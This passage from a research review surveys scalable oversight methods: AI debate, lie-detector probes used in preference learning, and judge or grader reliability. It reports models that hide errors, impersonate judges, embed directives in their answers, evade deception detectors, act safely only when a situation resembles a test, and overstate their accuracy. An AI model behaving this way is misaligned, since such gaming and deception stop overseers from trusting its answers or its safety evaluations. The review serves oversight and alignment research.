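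A simpler test produced broadly similar results. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, sampled up to 20 solutions to each of ten programming problems and selected those that did best with the judge. With the judge alone, this selection raised the win rate but lowered accuracy, and adding a critic removed the effect. Ten problems are too few to estimate how much the critic helps.

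In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report that a newer form of debate, designed to stop debaters from hiding errors, failed outright. One model breaks a claim into parts, another estimates how likely each part is to be true, and the first then chooses which part to examine further. In theory, a debater gains nothing by hiding an error, but the models settled into uninformative play or exploited weaknesses in the estimates. Guan and Hou started from a model with only one billion parameters, so the result may not apply to stronger debaters. It does show that models can fail to learn honesty even when honesty is the best strategy in the game.

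Another experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests why it is hard to convince a judge of the truth. When they gave Bob the correct verdicts during training, he soon learned to classify Alice's solutions accurately but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. An opponent who knows that an answer is wrong may therefore still lose the debate.

### Text that is not an argument

The case for debate assumes that the judge weighs arguments. An embedded directive bypasses this by making the judge mistake the policy's text for part of its own instructions. An opponent can point this out, but the judge still reads the directive and may obey it before considering the objection.

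The runs by Kenton and colleagues are encouraging on this point. Impersonating the judge or the critic is close to embedding an instruction in the answer, and when Alice trained against Bob, her answers late in training no longer did this. Bob may have exposed the impersonation, or a real critique may have made a fake one less useful. The researchers did not test these explanations separately, and they say they do not fully understand which kinds of hacking debate prevents.

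In a debate, the opponent can also address the judge, so a trained critic could write its own directive. The bluffs and capital letters that Bob used on the weakened judge show that training will reward pressure if it works. A developer would therefore be wise to remove text that imitates a prompt from what both sides write before the judge reads it. Prover-verifier games, which also train models against each other, would need the same protection.

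### Lie detectors as part of the reward

A supervisor who can't judge whether an answer is correct may still be able to detect that it is deceptive. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* studies this possibility with a probe on the model's activations. The probe helps label the reward model's training data but doesn't directly reward or penalize the policy. Each training example pairs a truthful answer with a deceptive one. If the probe misses the deceptive answer, a simulated cheap labeller judges the pair and prefers the deceptive answer 73% of the time. If the probe flags it, a simulated expert judges the pair instead, and that figure falls to 12%.

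A detector that catches 60% of lies would let a lie win only about 36% of comparisons (0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 73%). But the lies it misses still win 73% of their comparisons, so a policy can gain by learning which lies the detector misses. The detector therefore has to catch nearly all lies.

With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14%, still about one in seven, for one with 405 billion. The trend was reliable when the detector caught at least 80% of lies. This is good news for scalable oversight, because many other methods seem likely to get worse as models grow. However, the larger models already lied less before reinforcement learning, which accounts for some of the improvement.

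Some policies also picked up stock phrases. Llama models tended to open with "Certainly" and close by offering more information. The smallest Qwen model's habit of announcing a disclosure, described earlier, is more worrying. Honest answers in this dataset often had to reveal something unwelcome, so the model may have learned to sound candid whether or not its answer was honest.

Detectors have two other limits. Those trained on a different set of lies flagged many honest answers. When set to catch 90% of lies, they flagged more than 30% of honest answers from Qwen models. Detectors also look for signs of deception, and an honest mistake may leave none. This could explain why a detector that had worked almost perfectly on a deliberately deceptive model did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' models, which may not have known that their answers were wrong.

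### Why a good safety score is ambiguous

Developers also use graders to test whether a model is honest and safe. But a reward-seeking model that believes the grader rewards good behaviour can pass such a test as easily as a model that shares its developers' goals.

Passing the test may then be only weak evidence that a model has the right goals. Suppose a developer puts the chance that a model is reward-seeking at 20%, and a model with the right goals would pass a test 98% of the time. If a reward-seeker would also pass 98% of the time, a pass leaves the chance at 20%. If it recognises only half of all tests, and passes those 98% of the time and the others 50% of the time, its overall pass rate is 74%, and one pass lowers the chance from 20% to about 16%. Many varied tests could lower it further, but only to the extent that the model fails to recognise them.

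Training on the failures may not help. Højmark and colleagues warn that it may change only the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards. The model might then behave differently if it concluded that nobody was grading it.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) reports a milder version of the problem in models trained in four deliberately flawed environments. Some models learned to act safely only in situations that resembled a test, and others learned to overstate how often their answers were correct. Their ordinary performance scores sometimes held steady or improved, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen nothing wrong.

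### Reasons for hope

Much of the manipulation in these experiments was crude. A short script or a quick reading would have found the impersonated judge in nine out of ten answers, and developers can screen out a known pattern before the next run. Screening works less well for fluent errors, but training can remain useful even if developers do not stop every kind of manipulation at once.

Better graders also help. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, which tested three judges from the Qwen2.5 family, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy eventually got 98% of its wrong answers past a judge of the same size, 78% past one with 3 billion parameters and 54% past one with 7 billion. But size alone doesn't make a judge reliable. Against the paper's smaller policy, judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families ended up accepting 47%, 76% and 89% of wrong answers. A developer should test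 several judges before choosing one.

Some tasks can be graded without a judge. In the same experiments, the larger policy gained 5.4 percentage points in accuracy when its reward came from an answer key, but none of the judges produced a detectable gain. Many open-ended tasks also have parts that a program can check. For a technical report, software can run the code, look up the quotations and recompute the totals, which leaves fewer claims for the judge to accept without verification.

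Graders may improve along with the models they supervise. If each generation grades the next, the relevant gap in ability is between neighbouring generations, and it could stay small even as models far surpass people. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four kinds of oversight game. Debate had the highest success rate at a fixed gap in ability, but in all four games the supervisor succeeded less often as the supervised model grew stronger. Small steps between generations would therefore make oversight easier, but a grader that has learned to reward manipulation could pass that fault on to its successor.
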